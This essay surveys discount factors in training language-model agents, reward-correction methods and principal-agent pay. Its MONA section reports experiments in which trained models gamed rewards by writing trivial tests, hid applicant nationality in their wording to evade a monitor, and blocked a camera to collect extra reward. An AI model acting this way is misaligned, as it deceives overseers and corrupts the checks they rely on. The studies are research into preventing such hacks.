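A language model working as an agent acts in turns. In each turn, it writes some text, calls a tool such as a search engine, and reads what the tool returns. According to *TRACE* (2026), the reward usually arrives only when the attempt is complete, for example from an automatic check of the final answer. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the final answer earns a reward of 1 or 0 and ends the attempt. In *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an attempt ends when the model declares the task complete or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

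Nothing that happens after a system's work is checked affects its reward, just as a breakdown after the plant manager leaves doesn't affect the manager's pay. If the check covers only a program's output, code that nobody can maintain gets the same reward as clean code with the same output.

Training on human ratings has a similar gap. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes how developers in 2022 and 2023 trained models on people's preferences between single responses of moderate length. A rater who judges a response right after reading it can account for its later effects only by predicting them.

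Many developers don't discount rewards within an episode. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Every turn in an attempt gets the same credit, whether it came early or late.

Giving every turn equal credit avoids impatience but makes it hard to learn which turns mattered. According to Zhang, agents' attempts now run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and in one coding setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). If a wrong tool call in turn 3 ruins an attempt, dozens of correct later turns get the same penalty. Zhang also proves that if the outcome depends on something the text leaves out, a record of the text, actions and rewards may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt.

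In published research on language-model agents, the usual problems are that training episodes end before costs appear and that costs are hard to trace to the actions that caused them. Low discount factors in training are less common. Companies disclose little about how they train their most capable models, so their practice may differ.

### Two experiments with the discount factor

Ma and colleagues give the clearest evidence of what a low training factor does to a language-model agent, because they trained the same models with and without discounting. The agents used simulated phone and computer apps to do tasks such as moving a wake-up alarm earlier and turning off all the others. After each turn, the experimenters reran the checks that decide whether the task is complete and rewarded the turn for any increase in the share passed. Completing the task earned a further reward of 1.

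With a discount factor of γ, a turn's credit for the final reward is multiplied by γ for every turn that follows it. At 0.95, the first turn of a successful 10-turn attempt gets 0.63 of that reward, and the first turn of a 40-turn attempt gets 0.14, so the factor favours short attempts. If a careful approach succeeds 90% of the time after 30 more turns and a hurried one succeeds half the time after 10, the careful approach is worth 0.19 of the final reward and the hurried one 0.30, although a user who doesn't mind waiting would prefer the careful one.

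The table gives the percentage of 168 test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs, for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. GiGPO is an earlier training method that uses 0.95 by default.

| Model size | ProCredit, factor 0.95 | ProCredit, factor 1 | GiGPO, factor 0.95 | GiGPO, factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| 9 billion | 68.2 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
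| 35 billion | 65.1 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 74.4 |

The two smaller models made attempts 9% and 20% shorter on average when trained with ProCredit at 0.95 than when trained with GRPO. They lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks, which need more steps. Ma and colleagues call this effect of discounting a "length tax".

Lack of skill cannot explain the difference, since the same models did better when only the discount factor changed. The result for the smallest model is weak, because its 3-point gain is only slightly larger than the spread between runs, and GiGPO shows almost no gain at that size. The experiment also covers only benefits that arrive late within a task, so it does not test whether agents leave costs behind after the task ends.

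A much lower factor worked best in the second experiment. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write small programs for graphics processors and to improve each one over eight turns. Each version received a score, and its credit was that score plus the discounted scores of all later versions. Of the combinations tried, adding up the scores with a factor of 0.4 gave the best results. A factor of 0.8 did worse.

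A discount factor of 0.4 discounts the future very steeply, giving the eighth version a weight of only 0.0016 in the credit for the first. Suppose one draft scores 1 and never improves, while another scores 0 at first and 1.5 in each of the seven later turns. At a factor of 0.4, the unchanging draft is worth 1.67 and the improving one 1.00, so training favours the draft with the worse final result. At 0.8, they are worth 4.16 and 4.74, so training favours the one that improves.

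The low factor probably worked because it made learning easier. *Kevin* describes two alternatives. One gives each turn only its own score, which fails to reward a poor draft that leads to a good program. The other gives every turn the best score of the attempt, which ignores what each turn contributed, so the model learns less from the same data. A factor of 0.4 is a compromise between them. The low factor did less harm here than it would in Ma and colleagues' tasks, because each version received its own score immediately.

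Developers may also want the early turns to count more. *MusaCoder* (2026), which also trains a model to write programs for graphics processors, ties the reward for a whole attempt to the score of the first version and uses later feedback only as a supplement. The model came to use fewer turns during training. This isn't misalignment if the user wants a working program on the first try, because that user also values early results more.

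### When short-sighted training gives better results

The idea that a low discount factor can help a patient designer is older than language-model agents. In 2015, Jiang and colleagues showed that a planner with little data can do better, judged by the designer's discount factor, if it plans with a lower one.

The experiment used 1,000 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states and two actions. An action could lead to any of five states, with random probabilities, and average rewards were between 0 and 1. The planner had to estimate these probabilities and rewards from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of 10 random actions each. Five runs give only 50 observations for 20 combinations of state and action.

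The experimenters created 1,000 data sets of each size for every problem. For each data set, they found the plan that looked best at each of 11 discount factors from 0 to 0.99. They then scored these plans in the true problem at a factor of 0.99. The best planning factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, rising with the amount of data. Planning at 0.99 would have been best if the estimates had been perfect.

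Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. A planner with a discount factor of 0 needs no forecast, because the only plan that can be best is to take the highest immediate reward in every state. As the factor rises, more plans could be best, depending on where the actions lead. When it is close to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible plans in a problem of this size are candidates. With more candidates, a bad one is more likely to look best by chance.

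This is why the part of their bound that covers estimation errors rises with the planning factor, so the factor that minimizes the whole bound is usually below the true one. As data accumulate, that part shrinks and the minimizing factor moves towards the true one.

The same pattern appeared when the planner knew the rules but could not explore every possibility. In RockSample, a standard planning task, the planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. Looking an intermediate number of steps ahead always earned the most reward, and the best number of steps rose as the planner ran more simulations.

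These experiments provide little evidence about rare, long-delayed disasters. In a random problem with 10 states, the effects of an action probably fade within a few periods, so a planner gains little from being patient. If one action led to a large loss 50 periods later, a planner with a discount factor of 0.5 would ignore it however good the data were.

Later work explained more exactly what a low factor does. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied temporal-difference learning, in which a program repeatedly corrects its estimate of a state's value using the next reward and the next state's estimated value. They proved that lowering the factor from γ_e to γ is equivalent to keeping γ_e and adding a penalty on large estimates, with some rescaling of the rewards and the learning rate. The penalty is the squared estimate multiplied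 by

(γ_e − γ)/(2γ)

This multiplier is 0.05 when the discount factor is 0.9 instead of 0.99. In the experiments, the lower factor helped most when data were scarce, covered all states about equally, and came from a process that moved slowly between states.

*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studied programs that learn only from existing records. It found that a low discount factor also makes a program plan more pessimistically. Planning with a factor of 0.9 gives the same plan as using 0.99 and assuming a 9% chance each period of landing in the worst possible state. This pessimism can help even when data is plentiful, if the program has no other form of caution.

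A low factor has the disadvantage of applying the same correction to every action. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* that lowering the factor has the same effect on the plan as mixing a fixed share of one common forecast into the forecast for every action. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 makes that share 1/11, which is like adding one imaginary observation to an action with 10 real ones and 100 to an action with 1,000. A sensible planner would instead correct most where it has the least data. In the paper's experiments, a low factor did poorly when some actions had far more data than others, and corrections chosen separately for each action did better.

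Rathnam and colleagues also note that low or zero discount factors are common in mobile health, medicine and education, especially where data are scarce. A health app with a factor of zero chooses each message for its immediate effect. If people learn to ignore frequent reminders, the app will send too many, even if its developers chose the factor only to avoid overfitting.

A low training factor is therefore poor evidence that a developer cares little about the future, because it may be the best choice for a patient developer with little data. The best factor should rise as the system learns more. Ma and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the larger models gained more from a factor of 1. However, model size differs from the amount of data, and their study did not test this explanation.

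### Technical debt

Software is a natural place to look for problems that appear after the episode ends. In 1992, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hurried code to debt. Releasing it early can be worthwhile, like taking out a loan, if the programmers soon rewrite it. Until they do, later changes take extra work, which he likened to interest.

Suppose leaving some code untidy saves an hour now but adds 0.2 hours to every later change. The saving is gone after five more changes. An agent whose training episodes each cover only one change always gains by leaving the code untidy. If the episodes covered an endless series of changes and the discount factor were 0.4 per change, the later work would count as only 0.13 hours, and the agent would still leave it untidy. At a discount factor of 0.95, the later work would count as 3.8 hours, and the agent would tidy up.

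In a test where a coding agent extends its own program over many rounds, the agent has to deal with any problems its earlier code causes. If the code gets harder to change from round to round, short-sighted training may be the cause. But an unskilled agent would produce the same result even if it were perfectly patient, because it would not know how to write better code.

When an agent writes code that is hard to extend, one way to test whether it lacks the skill is to ask it for code that will be easy to extend. If it then writes much better code, it already had the skill, and its training probably gave it too little reason to use it. If the code doesn't improve, the agent more likely lacks the skill. Showing that the discount factor is responsible would take a further experiment, such as retraining the agent with a different factor, as Ma and colleagues did.

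Records from firms are harder to interpret. In a July 2026 study, He and colleagues found that as firms' output of code doubled, the share of proposed changes that teams accepted (the merge rate) and the share they later undid (the revert rate) stayed flat. This is some evidence that code did not become much more likely to fail soon after release, but with twice the output, the same revert rate means twice as many reverts.

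Technical debt could grow without affecting either rate. Teams usually revert a change because it breaks something, but untidy code may work for years while slowing later changes. A better measure would be how long it takes to modify code a year or two after it was written. Even that wouldn't separate the effects of the agent's skill, its training, its instructions and the care of its reviewers.

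Asking a language model about its time preferences does not settle the question either. A model that chooses $20 now over $50 in three weeks may be imitating the people who wrote its training text. The choice is also over weeks, while the discount factor used in training usually applies to turns that may last seconds. Such answers would be more informative if they predicted how the model behaves when it actually chooses between early and late results, for example when managing someone's savings.

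### Learning the wrong goals from people's choices

Developers can also introduce a timing error before training, while working out the agent's goals. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes people's choices and infers the rewards that would explain them. To do this, it has to assume something about how people discount future rewards.

Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 per period is indifferent between a pleasure worth 1 today and a health benefit in ten periods. The health benefit must be worth 1/0.9¹⁰ ≈ 2.87 to them when it arrives. A program that assumes a factor of 0.99 would infer a value of only 1/0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.11. If it later had to choose between the same health benefit and a pleasure worth 2, both available on the same day, it would choose the pleasure, even though the person would prefer the health benefit.

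The program has wrongly inferred a lack of interest in health from behavior that reflects impatience. Lowering its discount rate will not help, because its estimate of the value of health is too low at every date.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1t). A reward one period away then has a weight of about 0.909. If the person is indifferent between 1 today and some benefit in 50 periods, the benefit's undiscounted value is 6. A program that assumes a constant discount factor of 0.909 per period would infer a value of 117, and might impose large sacrifices on the person to obtain it.

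Skalse and Abate proved that standard methods of inferring rewards are not robust to a wrong discount factor. A different constant factor may not solve the problem, because in Pitis's cliff-walker example, every constant factor below 1 puts the low and middle paths in the wrong order.

However, a wrong model of discounting does not always lead to worse decisions. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) simulated people trying to reach a distant goal, such as completing their physical therapy, when tempting distractions were closer. A program could intervene to make them temporarily more patient. The simulated people discounted hyperbolically, with weights of 1/(1 + kt), but some versions of the program assumed a constant discount factor.

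One established choice of constant discount factor is e⁻ᵏ, which is 0.905 when k = 0.1. A hyperbolic discounter with that k gives each period at least 0.909 times the weight of the one before, and this ratio rises with delay. The program therefore underestimates people's patience. Moore and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that it always intervenes when someone needs it to, provided it also models its interventions as fully effective. It does intervene too often, and they derive another constant factor that gives the same guarantee with fewer unnecessary interventions.

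When the program also had to learn how the simulated world worked, the versions with a constant discount factor did better than those with the correct hyperbolic model, even when the hyperbolic versions knew k exactly. The hyperbolic versions predicted more accurately how much people valued their options, but they more often failed to intervene when people needed help. In all these experiments, the program already knew the person's goal, but a program that had to infer the goal from the person's choices could still get it wrong if it assumed the wrong discounting.

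## Can the agent's rewards be changed so that it counts later costs?

A designer who cannot make an agent more patient may get the same result by changing its rewards. Suppose the agent's discount factor γ_A is fixed at 0.9 and the world's factor γ_W is 0.99. Either of two corrections would make the agent choose exactly as it would with a discount factor of 0.99. One raises the rewards of later periods, and the other gives the agent an immediate reward that depends on the state its action leads to.

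### Raising later rewards

The simpler correction multiplies the reward of period t by (γ_W/γ_A)ᵗ. The agent then discounts this larger reward as usual, which gives

γ_Aᵗ × (γ_W/γ_A)ᵗ rₜ = γ_Wᵗ rₜ

This is the reward's value to the world, so personal utility and world utility are now the same. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) uses this scaling to prove that suitable rewards exist for any agent with a discount factor above zero, if the task has a fixed length and the world does not discount.

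With our two discount factors, the multiplier grows by a factor of 1.1 each period. If a breakdown causes a loss of 2 in period 10, the agent's penalty is 5.19. The agent discounts that penalty to 1.81, which is also what the loss of 2 comes to at the world's discount factor. By period 50 the multiplier is 117, and no employer could pay bonuses that large for long. A program's rewards cost no money, but Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) warn in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that popular learning algorithms are very sensitive to changes in the size of rewards.

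Scaling also requires the designer to know the agent's discount factor precisely. If the factor is really 0.92, the agent will act as if it were 0.92 × 1.1 = 1.012. It will value a reward more the later it comes, and may put off a benefit forever. If the factor is really 0.88, the agent will act as if it were 0.968, which gives an effective horizon of 31 periods instead of 100.

### Paying for the next state

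The other correction uses V_W(s), the highest world utility that anyone could expect to achieve from state s onwards. If action a in state s leads to a next state s′, the agent's new reward is

r(s, a) + (γ_W − γ_A) E[V_W(s′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The added term is a next-state bonus that makes up for the part of the future that the agent's own discounting leaves out.

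The proof uses the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the reward from the best action and the discounted value of whatever comes next. For the world, it is

V_W(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ_W E[V_W(s′)] }

With the new rewards, the agent's own value V_A satisfies

V_A(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (γ_W − γ_A) E[V_W(s′)] + γ_A E[V_A(s′)] }

Substituting V_W for V_A makes the two terms with γ_A cancel, which leaves the world's equation, so V_W solves the agent's equation too. If rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1, a Bellman equation has only one bounded solution. V_A therefore equals V_W, and the agent gives every action the same value it has in the world's equation.

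For example, suppose a machine is either sound or worn. Servicing a sound machine yields a profit of 1 that period and keeps it sound. Skipping the service yields a profit of 3 that period but permanently wears the machine, which then earns 0.8 in every later period.

| Plan | Value to the agent, original rewards | Value to the world | Value to the agent, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service every period | 10 | 100 | 100 |
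| Skip the service now | 10.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

With its original rewards, the agent would skip the service to gain 0.2, and the world would lose 17.8. A sound machine is worth 100 to the world and a worn one 80. The agent therefore gets a bonus of 0.09 × 100 = 9 for leaving the machine sound and 0.09 × 80 = 7.2 for leaving it worn. The new rewards are 10 for servicing, 10.2 for skipping and 8 for each period with a worn machine. Servicing forever is now worth 10/0.1 = 100 to the agent, and skipping is worth 10.2 + 0.9 × 80 = 82.2.

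Unlike the scaled rewards, the bonus doesn't grow over time. Subtracting the same amount from every period's reward doesn't change the agent's choice, so the designer could replace the bonus with a penalty of 1.8 in every period that ends with a worn machine. To set that penalty, the designer only has to know that a worn machine is worth 20 less than a sound one.

Cheng and colleagues developed this formula for a different purpose. They deliberately lower a program's discount factor to make learning easier, and use the bonus to account for later rewards that the program would otherwise undervalue. In place of V_W, they use a guess based on expert knowledge or records of earlier attempts. As the program gains experience, they can raise its discount factor back to its original value, which phases out the guess. This clearly sped up learning in most of their tests with simulated robots.

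### Why ordinary reward shaping changes nothing

Programmers often add hints to a program's rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a score Φ and changes the reward to

r(s, a) + γ_A E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

This shaping cannot correct the agent's impatience, although it looks much like the next-state bonus. In each period the agent receives γ_A times the score of the next state, and one period later it loses that score. The agent discounts the loss by γ_A, so the two amounts cancel. Over a whole plan, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every plan. Cheng and colleagues note that such shaping preserves the order of policies, which helps a designer who wants to give hints without changing the goal.

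If the scores are 100 for a sound machine and 80 for a worn one, the shaped reward is −9 for servicing and −25 for skipping. Skipping is 16 worse in the first period, but the agent then gets −7.2 in every later period instead of −9, which gradually makes up the difference. Servicing forever is worth −90 in total and skipping is worth −89.8, so the agent still gains 0.2 by skipping.

Shaping works if the designer uses the world's discount factor in the added term and V_W as the score. The reward is then r(s, a) + γ_W E[V_W(s′)] − V_W(s), which is 0 for servicing, −17.8 for skipping, and 0 in every period with a worn machine. Each reward is minus the amount the world loses when the agent takes that action instead of the best one, so even an agent that ignores the future will service the machine.

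### Who knows the long-run value?

The next-state bonus is exact only if someone already knows V_W. A designer who knew both V_W and where each action leads could work out the best action without the agent. Like the wonderful life utility, which requires a list of everything the agent affects, the bonus relies on the designer's foresight instead of the agent's. It is most useful when people can recognize a good situation more easily than they can find the actions that lead to it.

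A rough estimate of how much less a worn machine is worth than a sound one is sometimes enough. If the designer's estimate is D, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 will service the machine whenever D is above 0.22, although the true difference is 20. For an agent with a factor of zero, D must be above 2.02, because only the bonus makes it count later costs.

In other cases, small errors add up. Suppose the estimated values are wrong by at most ε, apart from a constant that affects all states equally. Cheng and colleagues prove that the error costs the world at most

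((1 − γ_A)/(1 − γ_W))² ε

which is 100ε for our two factors. A more careful calculation gives a lower limit. The error changes the agent's valuation of any plan by at most (γ_W − γ_A)ε/(1 − γ_A), so the plan it chooses can fall short of the best one by at most twice that amount, with future rewards discounted at the agent's factor. Switching to the world's factor multiplies the shortfall by at most (1 − γ_A)/(1 − γ_W). The world's loss is therefore at most

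2(γ_W − γ_A)ε/(1 − γ_W)

or 18ε. If values run from 0 to 100 and the estimates are wrong by no more than 0.5, an agent with a factor of 0.9 can cost the world up to 9. For an agent with a factor of zero the limit is 99, because it may make a small mistake in every period.

The order of the estimates matters more than their size. In a small example, Cheng and colleagues had an agent walk along a row of ten squares, where it had to cross a penalty square to reach a larger benefit. For the estimates, they tried the values earned by a random walker and those earned by a short-sighted one. The random walker earned less from the starting square, but its values rose and fell along the row as the true values did, and the agent using them found the best route. The short-sighted walker's values led the agent the wrong way.

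A program can also learn corrected rewards from experience. Tessler and Mannor compared pairs of past attempts at a task and fitted new rewards so that the discounted totals ranked the attempts as the true, undiscounted totals did. They tested this on a simulated hopping robot. At a discount factor of 0.99, which worked best for ordinary training, the average score rose from about 3,200 to 3,400. Results varied more between runs as the factor fell, and each setting had only five runs. The method works only if the late consequences have occurred in at least one past attempt, so it would not help with a disaster that has never happened.

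### An agent that looks only one step ahead

When γ_A = 0, the next-state bonus becomes γ_W E[V_W(s′)]. The agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so later consequences affect its choice only through this bonus.

Scaling could not achieve this, because a reward that the agent ignores completely has no effect however much it is multiplied. Tessler and Mannor give an example with three routes. Two share a first step and have totals of 2 and −1, while the third starts with a different step and has a total of 1. An agent that counts only the first reward must value the first two routes equally, so no choice of rewards can rank the third between them. The bonus credits the shared first step with 2, the total of the better route that starts with it. The agent takes that step and then chooses again, so the bonus doesn't have to reproduce the full ranking.

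*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes deliberately training AI systems in this way, using "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each step, the system receives the ordinary reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved future prospects. Training adjusts each step using only that step's total and ignores everything that comes later. If the approval equals the true value of the next state, the system behaves optimally, as the proof above implies.

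A designer may want a short-sighted system because measured rewards can be wrong. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues address hacks that take several steps, such as tampering with a test early on and collecting the reward later. Ordinary training reinforces the tampering because it eventually leads to a reward. In MONA, the later reward does not influence the earlier step, so the system has no incentive to prepare the hack, even if no overseer would notice it.

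This protection depends on where the approval comes from. If the measured reward is flawed, its exact long-run value includes reward gained by hacking, so using that value as the approval would make the system tamper again. The overseer has to judge whether a step looks useful without seeing how much reward it later produced. In effect, Farquhar and colleagues accept less accurate foresight in exchange for plans that people can understand.

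### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a short program and then wrote the program itself. Another model graded the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower reward but wrote better programs. Each method had ten training runs.

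In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The experimenters had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model avoided the penalty but still scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in its wording by describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities in the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

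In the third test, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could collect two rewards by first blocking the camera with a box, then pushing both boxes into the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended. When the experimenters added noise to the approval, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but some with intermediate planning horizons still did well without blocking the camera.

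Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgement of the rewritten application with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. Hacking returned, because the trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its text and the fixed copy responded to that tone.

These experiments are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive it targets. They are less informative about realistic systems, because the experimenters built each task around a known hack and the two language-model tasks had only two steps. A fourth task, in which two models could collude in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because the models did not settle into collusion even with ordinary training.

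### What short-sightedness costs

MONA can only teach plans whose value an overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained perfectly with MONA does at least as well as the expert whose expected results are used to set the approval, and possibly better. But it will earn less measured reward than a system with ordinary training, and they do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and fix those systems' hacks.

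The method also does not prevent a hack within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognized the expected tests and printed the right answers. A system may even gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is a good one. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined whether a learned score could replace the overseer's. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using the MONA team's released data. A neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera and hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases, while one trained with exact approval never did so and completed the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath then trained two classifiers to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to hacking, and used the difference between their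 predictions as the approval score.

The best agent with this learned approval never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack it. Training also lasted at most about 3,000 steps, compared with around a million in the original experiments. A longer run might produce a capable agent that behaves well, or one that finds errors in the classifiers.

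### The cheapest bonus

When the agent is a person, the principal has to pay for the correction. The exact next-state bonus is often much larger than necessary. In the machine example, it is 9 for every period with a sound machine, but any bonus above 0.02 per period is enough to make the agent service the machine, as long as a worn machine earns none.

Finding the cheapest bonuses is difficult in larger problems. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) study a principal with a limited budget who can add a bonus to any action in any state. They prove that finding the best way to spend the budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. For instance, chance may put the agent in one of many situations, each requiring a different bonus and bringing the principal a different benefit. Choosing the bonuses that bring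 the greatest total benefit within the budget is then a well-known hard problem. For two broad classes of problem, they give fast methods that come close to the best result for the original budget but need slightly more than that budget. Neither party discounts in their model, so the difficulty doesn't come from impatience.

Employers also usually can't fine a manager more than the manager has been paid. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) builds this limit into contracts for learning programs by allowing only payments of zero or more. In the machine example, the owners would therefore have to withhold a bonus instead of charging 1.8 for a worn machine.

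### Paying a manager later

If the plant's owners can't reliably estimate the machine's condition, they can hold back part of the manager's pay and cancel it if signs of neglect appear. The longer they wait, the more they learn, but an impatient manager demands a larger sum for waiting. A payment n years away has to be 1/γ_Aⁿ for the manager to value it at 1 today. Its present cost to the owners is then (γ_W/γ_A)ⁿ, the same multiplier as in the scaled rewards. With a ten-year delay, that cost is 2.59.

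Suppose skipping the service would earn the manager 1 now, and that neglect has a 20% chance of coming to light in each year until it does. By year n, the owners will have discovered it with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. To prevent the neglect, they have to promise a bonus whose present cost to them is

(γ_W/γ_A)ⁿ/(1 − 0.8ⁿ)

The table gives this cost for managers with three discount factors, if the owners' factor is 0.99.

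| Years until the bonus is paid | Manager's factor 0.9 | Manager's factor 0.95 | Manager's factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.21 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 2.73 | 2.32 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 2.40 | 1.83 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 2.58 | 1.67 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 1.69 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 6.81 | 2.31 | 1.01 |

The best delay is five years for the most impatient manager and eight for the one with a discount factor of 0.95. If the manager is as patient as the owners, a longer delay is always better. The same is true for a patient manager who neglects the machine only because they plan to leave, provided the bonus can still be paid after they go. Deferring pay is therefore cheap when the problem is a short tenure, but expensive when it is impatience.

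DeMarzo and Sannikov (2006) analyse a richer version in *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous-Time Agency Model*. Their manager can secretly divert a firm's cash, so the investors promise future pay that rises after good results and falls after bad ones. Because the manager is less patient than the investors, postponing pay is costly, and they start paying out once the promised amount is large enough. Opp and Zhu (2015), in *Impatience versus Incentives*, study a similar conflict in contracts that no court enforces. An impatient agent prefers to be paid early, but delaying some pay gives the agent a reason to keep cooperating.

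A clawback avoids some of this cost by paying the manager now and taking the money back if neglect appears later. Suppose neglect is certain to appear within ten years. The owners could promise a bonus of 2.87 in year ten, which costs them 2.59 today. The manager values that bonus at 1 today, so he would accept a salary cut of only 1 in exchange, and the owners lose 1.59. With a clawback, the owners could instead pay 2.87 of the usual salary now and keep the right to reclaim it in year ten. This deters neglect as much as the bonus would, and the owners pay nothing extra. But they may have trouble collecting the money if the manager has spent it or disputes the claim.

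### Evidence from executive and bank pay

The timing of pay seems to affect what executives do. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, found that research spending grew more slowly in years when more of a chief executive's shares became free to sell. Firms had mostly set these dates several years earlier, so they are unlikely to be a response to current investment opportunities. However, this does not prove that the executives were impatient, because in Stein's model patient managers also inflate current earnings when they are about to sell stock.

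*Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2015) covers 371 American bank holding companies. Banks whose chief executives held more pensions and deferred pay in 2006, relative to their shares, had a lower risk of default and performed better during the crisis. Executives could lose this deferred pay if the bank failed, so they had a reason to be cautious. But banks that were already cautious may also prefer to pay this way, so the comparison is only moderate evidence that deferral made them safer.

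Laws that delay pay can also backfire. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp model a bank that has to motivate a manager to control risks. They find that a moderate required delay can make the manager more careful under some conditions, but a very long one always makes the manager less careful. A likely reason is that long delays make it so expensive to reward careful work that the bank accepts less of it. A regulator who considers only the benefit of waiting for more information would therefore require too long a delay.

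### When impatience helps the principal

An agent that gives little weight to the future has little interest in schemes whose benefits come late. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) uses this to help a principal who has to learn an agent's preferences over many rounds. In each round, the agent privately learns its type, which affects what both sides gain, and reports a type to the principal, who sees neither the agent's actions nor its rewards. The agent may lie, accepting a lower reward now, to mislead the principal into offering better terms later.

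Part of their solution is to delay the effect of the agent's reports, so that the agent behaves almost as if it cared only about the current round. Suppose a lie lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 now but could raise it by up to 1 in every round once the principal starts using the report. If the principal waits n rounds, the discounted gain from lying is at most γ_Aⁿ/(1 − γ_A), where γ_A is the agent's discount factor. The more impatient the agent is, the sooner the principal can safely use its reports. The gain falls below 0.1 after 44 rounds when γ_A is 0.9, but only after 688 rounds when it is 0.99.

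Wu and colleagues prove that, with this delay and a careful method of estimating the agent's rewards, the principal's total loss from not knowing the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. However, the principal has to act on old information during the delay, and the delay is less useful if the agent's preferences change quickly.

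Impatience discourages manipulation only when the agent must give up some reward now to get more later. If a lie brings an immediate reward and a later punishment, an impatient agent is more likely than a patient one to tell it.
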